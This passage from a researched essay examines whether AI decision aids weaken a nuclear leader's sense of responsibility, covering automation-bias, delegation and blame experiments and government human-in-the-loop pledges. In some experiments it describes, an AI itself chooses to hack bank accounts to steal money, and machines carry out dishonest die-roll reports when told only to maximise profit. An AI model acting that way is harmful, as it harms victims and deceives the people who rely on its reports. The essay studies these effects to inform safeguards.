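A different kind of experiment appears to show the opposite effect. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who assessed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. In some versions, the employee was the participant. An audit then blamed the team for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without identifying who had made it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two partners, with 100 assigning all of it to the employee.

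| Study | Who the employee was | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 3 | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | The participant | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Somebody else | 64 | 55 |

People took on seven to ten points more responsibility when their partner was an AI. In the remaining study, participants judged somebody else, and the gap was similar or slightly larger for both a serious mistake and a trivial one.

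Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to the AI's perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to act than a human colleague, so they placed more of the responsibility on the person who could have questioned or overruled it. Statistically, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants' views of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

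This is consistent with the results from the cadets, because the studies made different comparisons. Salatino and colleagues compared working with an AI to working without one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner to a human partner and had no participants work alone. Both results would follow if any partner makes people feel less responsible and a human partner does so more than a machine does.

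A president already gets a recommendation from the head of Strategic Command. If a program's recommendation replaced the commander's, the president might feel more responsible than before, because there would be no commander to share the decision with. If the president received both, he or she might feel less responsible. No experiment has compared all these arrangements, so these are predictions that researchers could test.

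The loan studies also differ from a nuclear crisis. Participants made no decision and faced no consequences, and their partner in the story was an equal, whereas a president outranks every adviser. The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. In the first study, answers varied much more with an AI partner than with a human one. Some people took nearly all the responsibility and others gave nearly all of it to the machine, and a policy has to work whichever kind of person holds office.

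The way people describe a machine may also affect how they assign responsibility. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) reports that Petersen and Almor told people about harm involving an AI and changed only the description. Participants assigned responsibility differently when they read "Dr. AI advised" than when they read "The AI system was used to advise", though the wording had less effect on people with more experience of such systems. The participants were judging a case from outside, but a general who says "the system recommends B" may similarly encourage a president to think of the system as someone who decides. "My staff used software to compare the strikes" makes it clear that people did the comparison.

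### Letting the machine do it

Effects are stronger when people can hand a task over completely. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with 12% to 16% in a version where they delegated the reporting to a machine and told it only whether to aim for accuracy or profit.

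The project included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*. People cheated most readily when they could name a goal and leave the method to the machine, which let them get the money without typing an instruction to lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers call for designs that make it "harder to hide behind the machine".

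*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports a similar pattern with generosity. Some participants decided how much money to transfer to another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. These participants were also more likely to involve the AI if they attributed more responsibility to it. They may have used the AI because they could blame it, or blamed it afterward to justify their choice.

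In both experiments the machine decided or acted, and the people who used it gained money by behaving badly. A president who hears a machine's ranking of the options and then chooses has not delegated the decision or the action, and would not profit in that way. These experiments alone therefore provide little evidence about how responsible such a leader would feel.

These results apply more to how the option menu is prepared. An official might tell a program to "find strikes that destroy at least 70% of the adversary's weapons" and let it pick the targets. The official would then have set a goal without specifying who would die, much as the participants asked for profit without asking for a lie. The president might later approve a strike that nobody involved would have drawn up by hand. This is an inference from a game with small payments to war planning, but a rule about who gives the final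 order would not remove the risk.

### From the feeling to the decision

A weaker feeling of responsibility would be a problem in itself to those who think that anyone who orders mass death ought to feel its full weight. The claim that it makes nuclear war more likely needs a further argument:

1. Advice from a machine makes a leader feel less responsible.
2. A leader who feels less responsible checks the advice less carefully, or is less reluctant to use force.
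3. So advice from a machine makes a wrongful nuclear strike more likely.

The Australian Army Research Centre describes a version of this argument about ordinary soldiers. Pessimists fear that the more soldiers can blame their technology when things go wrong, the less care they will take to prevent mistakes.

The experiments with cadets support the claim that advice makes people feel at least a little less responsible than they would with no aid. No researcher has measured the effect in a head of state, and the stakes of a nuclear crisis could make it larger or smaller. A president might feel so responsible for a nuclear order that a ranking of the options made no difference, or might find the responsibility so hard to bear that sharing it was a relief.

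There is some direct evidence that people check a machine's advice more when they feel responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that participants in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This result is more encouraging than that of Skitka's other experiment, in which the word "Verify" had no effect.

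However, people who are held accountable do not always feel responsible, as the 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues shows. Holding some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not prove that the feeling caused the checking. It does suggest that holding people accountable works only if they come to feel accountable.

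Pagliari and colleagues review research that supports the same conclusion. People pay closer attention to events they feel they control, and brain recordings show that they monitor the results of their actions less when their sense of agency is weaker. The review also describes an experiment in which a car's safety system got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but they were no longer engaged in driving and failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle. A president who reads out the code and names an option may be just as disengaged.

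More careful checking would not catch every mistake. Some students in the life-support simulation opened all the right readings but failed to take them in, and a president on the telephone has few readings to open. A president who feels fully responsible can still ask the general where a casualty figure came from and whether the radars have confirmed the attack. Those questions take seconds, and feeling responsible could probably help most by prompting a president to ask them.

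### Does feeling less responsible weaken restraint?

The evidence here is much weaker. In the 2023 drone experiment, ratings of responsibility fell from 84 to 59, but the share of attacks did not change significantly. Cadets with the recommendation chose the less deadly action in 96% of trials, compared with 93% with the risk scale and 94% with the simple marker. Cadets felt least responsible in the condition where their decisions were best on average. But the program's advice was sound by the researchers' standard, so the experiment could not show what happens when cadets feel less responsible and the advice is bad.

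The shock counts in the experiments on giving orders are no clearer. In the first experiment by Caspar and colleagues, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents, about 32 out of 60 compared with 29. In the second, they ordered fewer, 31 compared with 36. In the first experiment, the researchers also found no relation between how much a woman's sense of agency dropped when she gave orders and how many extra shocks she ordered.

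The main evidence that distance from an act weakens restraint comes from experiments on delegation, which involve petty dishonesty for money. Most people who would misreport a die roll through a computer would presumably still hesitate to use one to destroy a city. The experiments also cannot show that people cheated because they felt less responsible, since the machine made cheating easier to deny and spared them from telling the lie themselves.

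The risk that a leader acts on bad advice is the chance that the advice is bad multiplied by the chance that the leader then follows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human planners recommend the wrong strike in 10% of crises and the president follows the wrong recommendation half the time. The risk is 5%. If a program recommends the wrong strike in 6% of crises and the president, who feels less responsible, follows it 70% of the time, the risk falls to 4.2%, even though the president checks the advice less well. If the program were wrong in 9% of crises, the risk would be 6.3%.

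The argument therefore holds only if any improvement in the advice is too small to make up for weaker checking. Nobody can measure how often a program would recommend the wrong nuclear strike, so whether that condition is met remains an open question. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that this uncertainty is a reason to protect the president's sense of responsibility, which is a safeguard that does not depend on trusting the program.

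### Roger Fisher's proposal

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiation specialist, made the most famous proposal for using felt responsibility as a safeguard. In *Preventing Nuclear War* (1981), he suggested putting the nuclear launch codes in a capsule implanted next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president and carry a butcher's knife. Before launching nuclear weapons, the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands and cut out the capsule.

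Fisher thought that presidents discussed nuclear war in language that hid the killing. A president can order option B in a few calm words to an officer on the telephone. Under Fisher's plan, he would have to look at one innocent person and kill them before he could kill millions of others. In the terms of the experiments on giving orders, the plan would make the commander carry out a killing himself.

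Fisher wrote that friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that "He might never push the button." Their objection is serious because deterrence depends on adversaries believing that a president could respond to a nuclear attack, and a leader known to be incapable of responding might invite an attack. The reply also sounds like a joke at the Pentagon's expense, since killing millions ought to be harder than killing one person.

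Fisher's plan would also discourage every launch equally, because the president would have to kill the volunteer whether the attack was real or a false alarm. The plan would strengthen restraint, but it wouldn't help the president tell the two situations apart or notice that the casualty estimate for option B had left out a city.

It would not isolate responsibility either. Many people who accept full responsibility for a decision could not stab somebody, while a callous president might do it easily. The plan works partly through disgust, and partly by confronting the president with one person instead of a number of deaths that people struggle to feel. The second effect addresses the psychic numbing in the surveys about Iran, which is different from a lack of responsibility, because a president could feel entirely responsible for two million deaths and still be numb to them.

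### Too much responsibility

The Pentagon's reply applies beyond Fisher's plan, because a leader who feels too much responsibility may be unable to act, just as one who feels too little may be careless. Inaction would often be the safer failure in the American system, where the default is not to launch, but Chambers and colleagues warned that hesitation can also be a mistake.

A strong sense of responsibility may also push a president towards launching. The president is responsible for protecting the country as well as for the people a strike would kill. The aide who pressed Borger to respond in the virtual-reality simulation was appealing to the duty to protect the country. Whether feeling responsible restrains a president depends on which deaths weigh most, and a countdown to the loss of the silos draws attention to deaths at home.

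Accountability can also distort judgement. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed decades of experiments and found that having to justify a decision improves thinking only under particular conditions. It works best when people know before they decide that they will have to explain how they decided to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. People tend to give the answer the audience wants if they know what it is, and to look for reasons why they were right if they have already committed themselves.

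A president during an attack warning meets few of the conditions in which accountability improves judgment. The head of Strategic Command has just recommended an option, so the president knows what at least one listener favours. After a disaster, following a tested system might also be easier to defend than overruling it on a hunch, so fear of blame could increase automation bias. A president who expected to explain which questions he or she had asked would have a better reason to check the advice than one who expected to answer only for the result.

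People who feel the most responsible may even be more likely to turn to a machine. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, more generous participants, who were more uncomfortable behaving selfishly, were more likely to involve the AI. The stakes were small sums of money, and participants were free to hand over the choice. If leaders behave the same way, the president most troubled by the deaths on the list could also be the most relieved that a program had already put option B first.

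## Do more people in the decision catch the machine's errors?

Any of the people around a president who relies on a machine might catch its mistakes. Adding more people between the program and the order counters automation bias only if they check the program's work, and each of them may check less because the others are there.

### What bystanders do

The classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility followed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. A newspaper reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing to help her. Later researchers found this account badly exaggerated. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that witnesses hold back because other people are also watching, not because they don't care.

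Students sat alone in small rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. One supposed student, actually a recorded voice, said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Some students believed only they could hear him. Others believed one or four more students were also listening, but could not find out what those students were doing.

| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the voice was cut off | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener would report it by then |
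|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the paper to these results to estimate the chance that at least one listener acts. If each of n listeners acts independently with probability P, that chance is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. By the time the voice was cut off, five listeners would have been no more likely than one to get help for the victim. Earlier in the seizure they would have been less likely to, because after 45 seconds about half of the students who thought they were the only listener had acted, and none of those who thought there were five listeners had.

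Many of the students who failed to report the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do. Students in the larger groups also said that the other listeners had made no difference to what they did, although the results show otherwise. Asking officials whether they rely on their colleagues to catch mistakes may therefore reveal little.

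Later research is more encouraging about crowds. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) points out that decades of experiments had tested whether an individual helps, but had revealed little about whether anyone does. The researchers studied security camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because each person may be a little less likely to help when others are present, even if someone usually does. People in a street can also see how others react, which the students on the intercom could not.

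Responsibility should be less diffuse in a chain of command than in a crowd of strangers, because officers have training, assigned jobs, and superiors who know who is responsible for what. A duty officer who sees a missile warning can hardly assume that dealing with it is someone else's job.

But a chain also has weaknesses that a crowd lacks. People in a chain mostly see what the previous person passed on, which already looks finished, whereas everyone in a crowd sees the same emergency. Rank discourages objections, and advisers on the president's call stay silent unless the president asks for their views. Nobody may be responsible for checking the program's output, even if everyone's other duties are clear.

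### Two people watching one machine

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether pairs resist automation bias better than individuals. This is the flight simulation study described earlier, in which the word "Verify" made no difference. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs.

Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. People often work harder at familiar tasks when someone else is present, but they tend to make less effort when a group shares the work. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

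One student in each pair steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

Adding a second person had no significant effect on how often participants followed the aid's wrong instructions or missed events it failed to announce. On average, they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. If two people had each caught wrong instructions independently at this average rate, and either could have stopped the response, a pair would have followed only about 1.8 of the six.

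The experiment tested a fairly weak second check. The co-pilots had sums to do, looked at the same screen as the pilots, and had only just learned the task. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The result is good evidence against relying on a busy colleague, but much weaker evidence against using a trained checker who has no other work.

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell studied professional pilots in two-person crews. These crews also made automation errors, and neither special training nor prompts to verify the aid's output helped. After a false engine fire message, crews "remembered" signs of fire that had never appeared, just as lone pilots had. Agreement between two witnesses is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if the same message led both to expect the same thing. Skitka notes that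 the NASA study of crews included no lone pilots for comparison, so it shows that the bias persists in crews but not whether a second pilot reduces it a little.

People may also treat the machine as a colleague who shares the work. In Skitka's earlier comparison of students with and without an aid, those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for monitoring tended to follow more wrong instructions and miss more unannounced events. They answered that question after the test, so some may have been explaining mistakes they knew they had made. But if the link is real, a person in a pair has both a partner and a machine to rely on.

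### Why the two-person rule does not solve this

The two-person rule, the best-known nuclear safeguard involving two people, is meant to guard against errors and unauthorised acts by people, rather than errors by a machine. Two authorised people must be present for any work on a nuclear weapon and for certain steps of a launch, and each must be able to recognise if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. In a missile launch centre, both officers check the coded order, and neither can launch alone.

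The rule protects against an officer who has turned traitor, lost their mind or made a mistake. It suits that purpose because the check has a right answer. Each officer can see whether the code in the message matches the code in the safe without trusting the other's opinion.

Two officers who followed the rule perfectly would still launch on a genuine order based on a false alarm, because they can verify that the order is authentic but cannot judge whether it is wise. The message specifies which plan to carry out, but not what the satellites detected, how a program ranked the options or who checked the casualty estimate.

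A second judgement on whether to use nuclear weapons would have to come before the president reads out the code. Nobody in the American system has both the job of making that judgement and the power to say no. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons does not require two people to agree to start a nuclear war, though its name could easily suggest that. The next section covers whether a leader should have to consult others or obtain their agreement.

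### How a second reviewer can make things worse

Engineers often make a system safer by duplicating its parts, such as an aircraft's engines. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this reasoning can fail for people. He was discussing proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. A guard who knows that others are on duty may relax, whereas an engine runs the same way with or without a second one.

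Sagan also warned that guards can all fail for the same reason, and that hiring more of them raises the chance that one is working for the enemy. He added that managers who believe a site has become safer may take more risks with it, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

In an invented example, a decision aid gives wrong advice, and any reviewer can veto it before it reaches the president. A single reviewer accepts wrong advice 60% of the time.

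| Arrangement | Chance that each reviewer accepts wrong advice | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 60% |
| Two reviewers who judge independently | 60% | 36% |
| Two reviewers who each relax because of the other | 80% | 64% |
| A second reviewer who copies the first | 60% | 60% |

If one reviewer accepts 60% of the machine's errors, two independent reviewers who each accept 60% let through only 36%. But if having a colleague makes each reviewer relax and accept 80%, together they let through 64%, and the president would be safer with one reviewer. The break-even point is an acceptance rate of about 77% each. A second reviewer who simply copies the first catches no additional errors. The students in Darley and Latané's intercom experiment came close to breaking even, because each extra listener made the others less likely to act, by almost exactly enough to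 cancel the benefit of having more people.

Reviewers can also miss the same mistakes even when none of them makes less effort. Suppose that half of the aid's mistakes are obvious and each reviewer accepts 20% of them, while the other half are hidden and every reviewer accepts them all. Each reviewer then accepts 60% of mistakes overall. Two reviewers working separately and equally hard would both accept 4% of the obvious mistakes and all of the hidden ones, or 52% overall, compared with 36% in the table. Ten such reviewers would still let through half of the mistakes, whereas one person with a different source of information might find some of the hidden ones.

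Giving more people a veto also blocks more good advice. If each reviewer independently rejects sound advice 10% of the time, two reviewers will block it 19% of the time. That may be acceptable when the advice is to launch, because the default is to do nothing. It would be terrible if the aid had correctly reported that an attack warning was false and a reviewer kept the report from the president.

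Most people around a leader can object to a decision but not veto it, like the officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. A second person who notices a mistake therefore helps only if the leader changes the decision.

### Four people and one wrong number

Suppose that in the invented twelve-minute case, the program's population data leave out a city, so it estimates that option B would kill two million people when it would actually kill five million. Four people could have caught the error.

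The modeller built the part of the program that estimates deaths and tested it thoroughly on the data she had. She knows the data will go out of date, but expects the analysts who use the program to compare its results with current maps.

The analyst receives estimates for dozens of strikes. An estimate of two million looks plausible for a strike on bases and missile fields, the program has passed its tests, and a senior officer will read the file before it goes further. So the analyst spends his time on a target that seems to have moved.

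The head of Strategic Command, who gives the briefing, reads the figure from a summary. His staff have handled these estimates for years, and a president who doubts one can ask about it.

With ten minutes left, the president asks whether the casualty figures have been checked. The general answers truthfully that they went through the full review process, and she takes this to mean that they were checked.

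Four people have now handled the number, and none of them has compared it with a map. The modeller relied on people later in the chain to check it, the president relied on people earlier in the chain, and the two in between relied on both. Each could give a sensible reason for doing so. The president may even feel more confident in the number because so many experts handled it, although they added no independent evidence that it was right.

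Leaving the final decision to the president can make officials less careful, as Sagan argued that adding guards can make other guards less careful. Officials may approve a program after less testing because the president will make the final choice, and the president may trust the program because officials approved it.

Real crews have made the same kind of mistake. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser passed on the false report that the aircraft was descending without checking it. The false alarms of June 1980 ended better because officers could compare different data. The number of people involved mattered less than whether any of them had information the others lacked.

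### Who answers for the outcome?

Suppose that the president orders option B, five million people die, and an inquiry finds the missing city. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes one way such inquiries go wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, which protects the system's reputation and the organisation that built it.

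In the invented case, the analyst would be an obvious target for blame, since he was the last person with time to look at a map. The crew of the Vincennes were also an obvious target, even though their displays were poor. A president is less like the operators Elish has in mind, because he or she has far more power over the system and over any inquiry. The president might be blamed instead of the program, or might escape blame while the staff take it.

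The philosopher Jannik Zeiser asks whether the decision was fully the president's in the first place. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three questions that people usually run together:

- Who deserves blame or punishment?
- Who can explain and justify the decision?
- Whose values does the decision express?

He calls the last of these attributability. In his example, a recruiter named Susan uses a program to rank job applicants. She cares about diversity and is wary of workaholics, but she does not know how the program weighs experience against other qualities. If she hires the person it recommends, the choice partly expresses values that she never examined or endorsed. Zeiser concludes that this makes the decision less hers, even if the program made no mistake.

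The same argument applies to a ranking of strikes. In the earlier scoring example, the size of the penalty for deaths decided whether option A or option B came first. A president who picks B because it is at the top has adopted somebody's view of how much those deaths matter, perhaps without knowing it. On Zeiser's account, for the decision to be her own, she would have to know about the penalty and endorse it, or be able to change it. Happening to agree with it would not be enough. He adds that even a program that only describes a situation, without recommending anything, can weaken a person's ownership of a decision.

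This argument has limits. A president who accepts a general's ranking also adopts values she may not have examined, so the problem did not begin with machines. A program's penalty for deaths helps determine whether the president picks A or B, but the decision to launch at all may still be entirely hers. And Zeiser does not excuse people who cannot explain their choices, since someone may deserve blame for negligently relying on a program they did not understand.

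### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that a machine adviser can take some of the blame away from the human, though usually not most of it. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either working or switched off, and the story ended in either a crash or a narrow escape. Participants rated each party's responsibility from -100 to 100.

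After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the AI 47 points more responsible if the AI had been working. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the two about equally responsible. The AI therefore received a larger share of the credit than of the blame, although participants described it as a tool throughout.

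Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story with 194 people, using an ordinary warning system without AI. They concluded that a simple tool does not share responsibility, but the driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points when the tool was working. They could not distinguish this drop from chance in their main analysis, but it is close enough to the 28-point drop with AI that the label "AI" may matter less than they suggest.

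The human's request seems to make a bigger difference. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 British and American participants that an AI had stolen money by hacking bank accounts, and varied what the AI's user had told it to do. Participants gave each party a separate blame score from 0 to 100.

| How the theft came about | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
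|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

A president who orders option B has approved a particular strike, so observers would probably blame her as they would the user who asked for the hacking. An official who gave a program only a goal and let it pick the targets might get less blame.

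Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, making the story closer to that of a decision aid. When the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did so, participants judged the person more of a cause than the AI. Adding the AI's developer to the story made participants see the person as less of a cause, but did not change their view of the AI. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so adding one party did not automatically lower another's score. A long list of contractors, modellers and analysts might reduce a leader's blame in the same way.

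The people making these judgements about traffic and theft had nothing at stake. Carro and Lagnado's review of earlier work also found that results vary with the setting. In studies of self-driving cars, people tended to blame the system more than the human, while in healthcare they blamed both about equally. After a nuclear strike, the public's judgement would also depend on whether they supported the president and which country's cities had been destroyed.

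### The commander's responsibility

One reply to Elish and Zeiser is that the president's office makes her responsible for the order, whether the advice came from a general, a program or nobody. In military tradition, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. The president could also have asked more questions or refused every option, and she sought a job that includes this duty.

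Lawyers use "command responsibility" more narrowly. A superior can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Giving an unlawful order is enough to make a president responsible without this doctrine. A program cannot stand trial or go to prison, so it cannot replace the president as defendant.

The reply is convincing about who must answer to the public, but less convincing that this person should always take most of the blame. As Zeiser notes, we usually think blame is fair only when people knew what they were doing and had control over it. In the invented case, the president had control but lacked a fact she could not have discovered in ten minutes. Her government had years to decide how to test the program and who would keep its population data up to date, and it may be fairer to blame her and her predecessors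 for how they used that time.

Blaming one person also doesn't have to reduce another's responsibility. The official who let the program run on old data can be fully to blame for that, and the president is no less responsible for ordering a strike. But people in the chain may think that responsibility is divided. If the analyst hears that the president answers for everything, he may conclude that she answers for the casualty estimate too, and leave the map in the drawer.

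## Which procedures would keep the judgement with the leader?

Governments have mostly responded to the prospect of AI in nuclear command by promising that a human will stay in control. That promise would not have helped in the case of the missing city, where people handled the number at every step and a president gave the order. A more useful promise would also cover how officials prepare the options.

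### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, collects the main texts up to July 2026 in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The pledge covers the steps before and after the decision, and implies that a human makes the decision itself.

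The word "informing" extends the pledge to the preparation of options, because a list of strikes and a casualty estimate both inform the president. But the three governments did not explain which actions count as critical. An analyst who glances at a program's ranking and forwards it is also "involved", so the governments could keep the pledge without anyone checking the ranking.

The Biden administration repeated the promise in its nuclear policy review of October 2022, using the phrase "human in the loop". The Pentagon had defined that phrase in 2012 for weapons that cannot attack a target until an operator selects and authorises it. The definition fits advice poorly, because a program that ranks strikes never fires anything. A human is therefore always in the loop, even if that human gives the ranking little thought. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the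 loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but left out the 2022 review's words "all actions critical to". It is unclear whether the change was meant to widen the promise, narrow it or do neither.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention the information or options given to a leader, so a president who ordered an option because a machine put it first would still be acting in line with their statement.

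The US Congress has mainly addressed what happens after the president decides. In section 1638 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025, it declared that AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". This rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but does not limit one that advises the president. The Arms Control Association still cited this provision as Congress's position in July 2026.

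Other nuclear states have made looser statements. Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons whatever use it made of AI. China wrote in 2025 that humans must take "ultimate responsibility". Russia told the treaty's 2026 conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. An Indian delegate told the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan also supports the principle.

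### The vote at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed. In it, member states demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urge nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

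The demand applies to whole systems, so it would probably cover a program that ranks strikes. The members also worry about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which fairly describes a skewed list of options. They mention automation bias as a problem in training data and algorithm design, but don't address its effect on a leader who reads the output. The resolution is not legally binding and does not define control or oversight.

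The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Assembly's disarmament committee had earlier voted 115 to 8, with the same opponents except the Central African Republic (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

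In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered by France, the French, British and US governments objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their pledge about "informing and executing" decisions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, gives the other explanations. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first, and China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and what they disclose.

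The United States also warned that year against "a global governance regime" for AI, but it was objecting to a separate resolution on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Some supporters also had doubts. An unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), records Switzerland's complaint that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Japan, which abstained, wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government wants machines to make launch decisions.

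| Commitment | Does it cover the launch decision? | Does it cover the preparation of options? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Takes a human decision for granted | Yes, where an action is "critical" |
| US and China, 2024 | Yes | No |
| US Congress, fiscal year 2025 | Only how others carry it out | No |
| US, May 2026 | Takes a human decision for granted | Yes, but without defining the human's task |
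| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Yes | Probably, if the software is part of the command system |

None of these texts bars AI from generating or ranking strikes. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) criticises existing efforts for not dealing adequately with decision-support systems. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn this broad principle into operational safeguards.

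### Changing what the president sees

A safeguard for the president's call has to fit into a few minutes. The times below are rough estimates, based on thinking through the steps rather than timing a rehearsal.

One proposal is to record the president's view before showing the AI's ranking of the options. An officer would describe the warning and ask what the president wants to achieve, what evidence would justify waiting, and how many deaths would be too many. The best support for this comes from the study of airline pilots, who chose a poor route more often when a computer suggested it than when they had to work out their own. The aircraft identification tests can't show how much answering first helps, because no group heard the AI's answer before giving its own.

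Recording a first view would take a minute or more, and it could cause algorithm aversion, because people like to stick with what they have said. A president who had declared the attack real might reject a correct report that a sensor had failed. Recording her aims and questions would be safer than recording a choice of strike, since she can change her mind about a strike without giving up her aim.

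A screen could also show the evidence and the effects of each option without ranking them. In the icing experiment, a wrong display did less harm when it only described the problem than when it also recommended a response, although the life-support experiment found no such difference. Judging by the Belgian cadets' ratings, leaving out the recommendation may not fully protect the president's sense of responsibility. She would also need perhaps two more minutes to compare the options. She might instead ask the general which option he would choose, and he might be repeating the program's answer.

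There is more direct support for a rule that the list of options always include waiting and non-nuclear action. In Weiner's survey, more people declined to launch when the list included that choice. Planners would have to describe waiting as fully as they describe a strike, including when the radars will report, which forces would survive and what the president could still order afterwards. An entry that read "do nothing and lose the missiles" would meet the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. The president might need 30 seconds to hear a proper description.

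Listing waiting as an option only reminds the president of a power she already has. Critics could fairly object that it pushes her towards restraint, but leaving it out pushes her towards action. Non-nuclear options need more care, and the list should not present a conventional attack on an adversary's nuclear launchers as the safe choice, since it could provoke a nuclear attack.

If machine-made content were labelled, the president would be less likely to mistake a program's estimate for a general's opinion. RSIS warns that an AI's recommendations can seem more objective than a person's, especially under pressure. A useful label would stay with the number from the first file to the briefing and give its source, the age of the data and a range. Reading out "two to six million, from a program using population data four years old" instead of "two million" would add about five seconds.

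A label that is only a reminder to be careful will probably fail, as the word "Verify" did in Skitka's experiment. Labels can also mislead, as when the cadets favoured a supposedly well-tested adviser that was no more accurate than the other. A president who distrusts computers might dismiss a correct warning about a faulty chip because it is labelled "AI". The range and age of the data are therefore more useful to her than that label.

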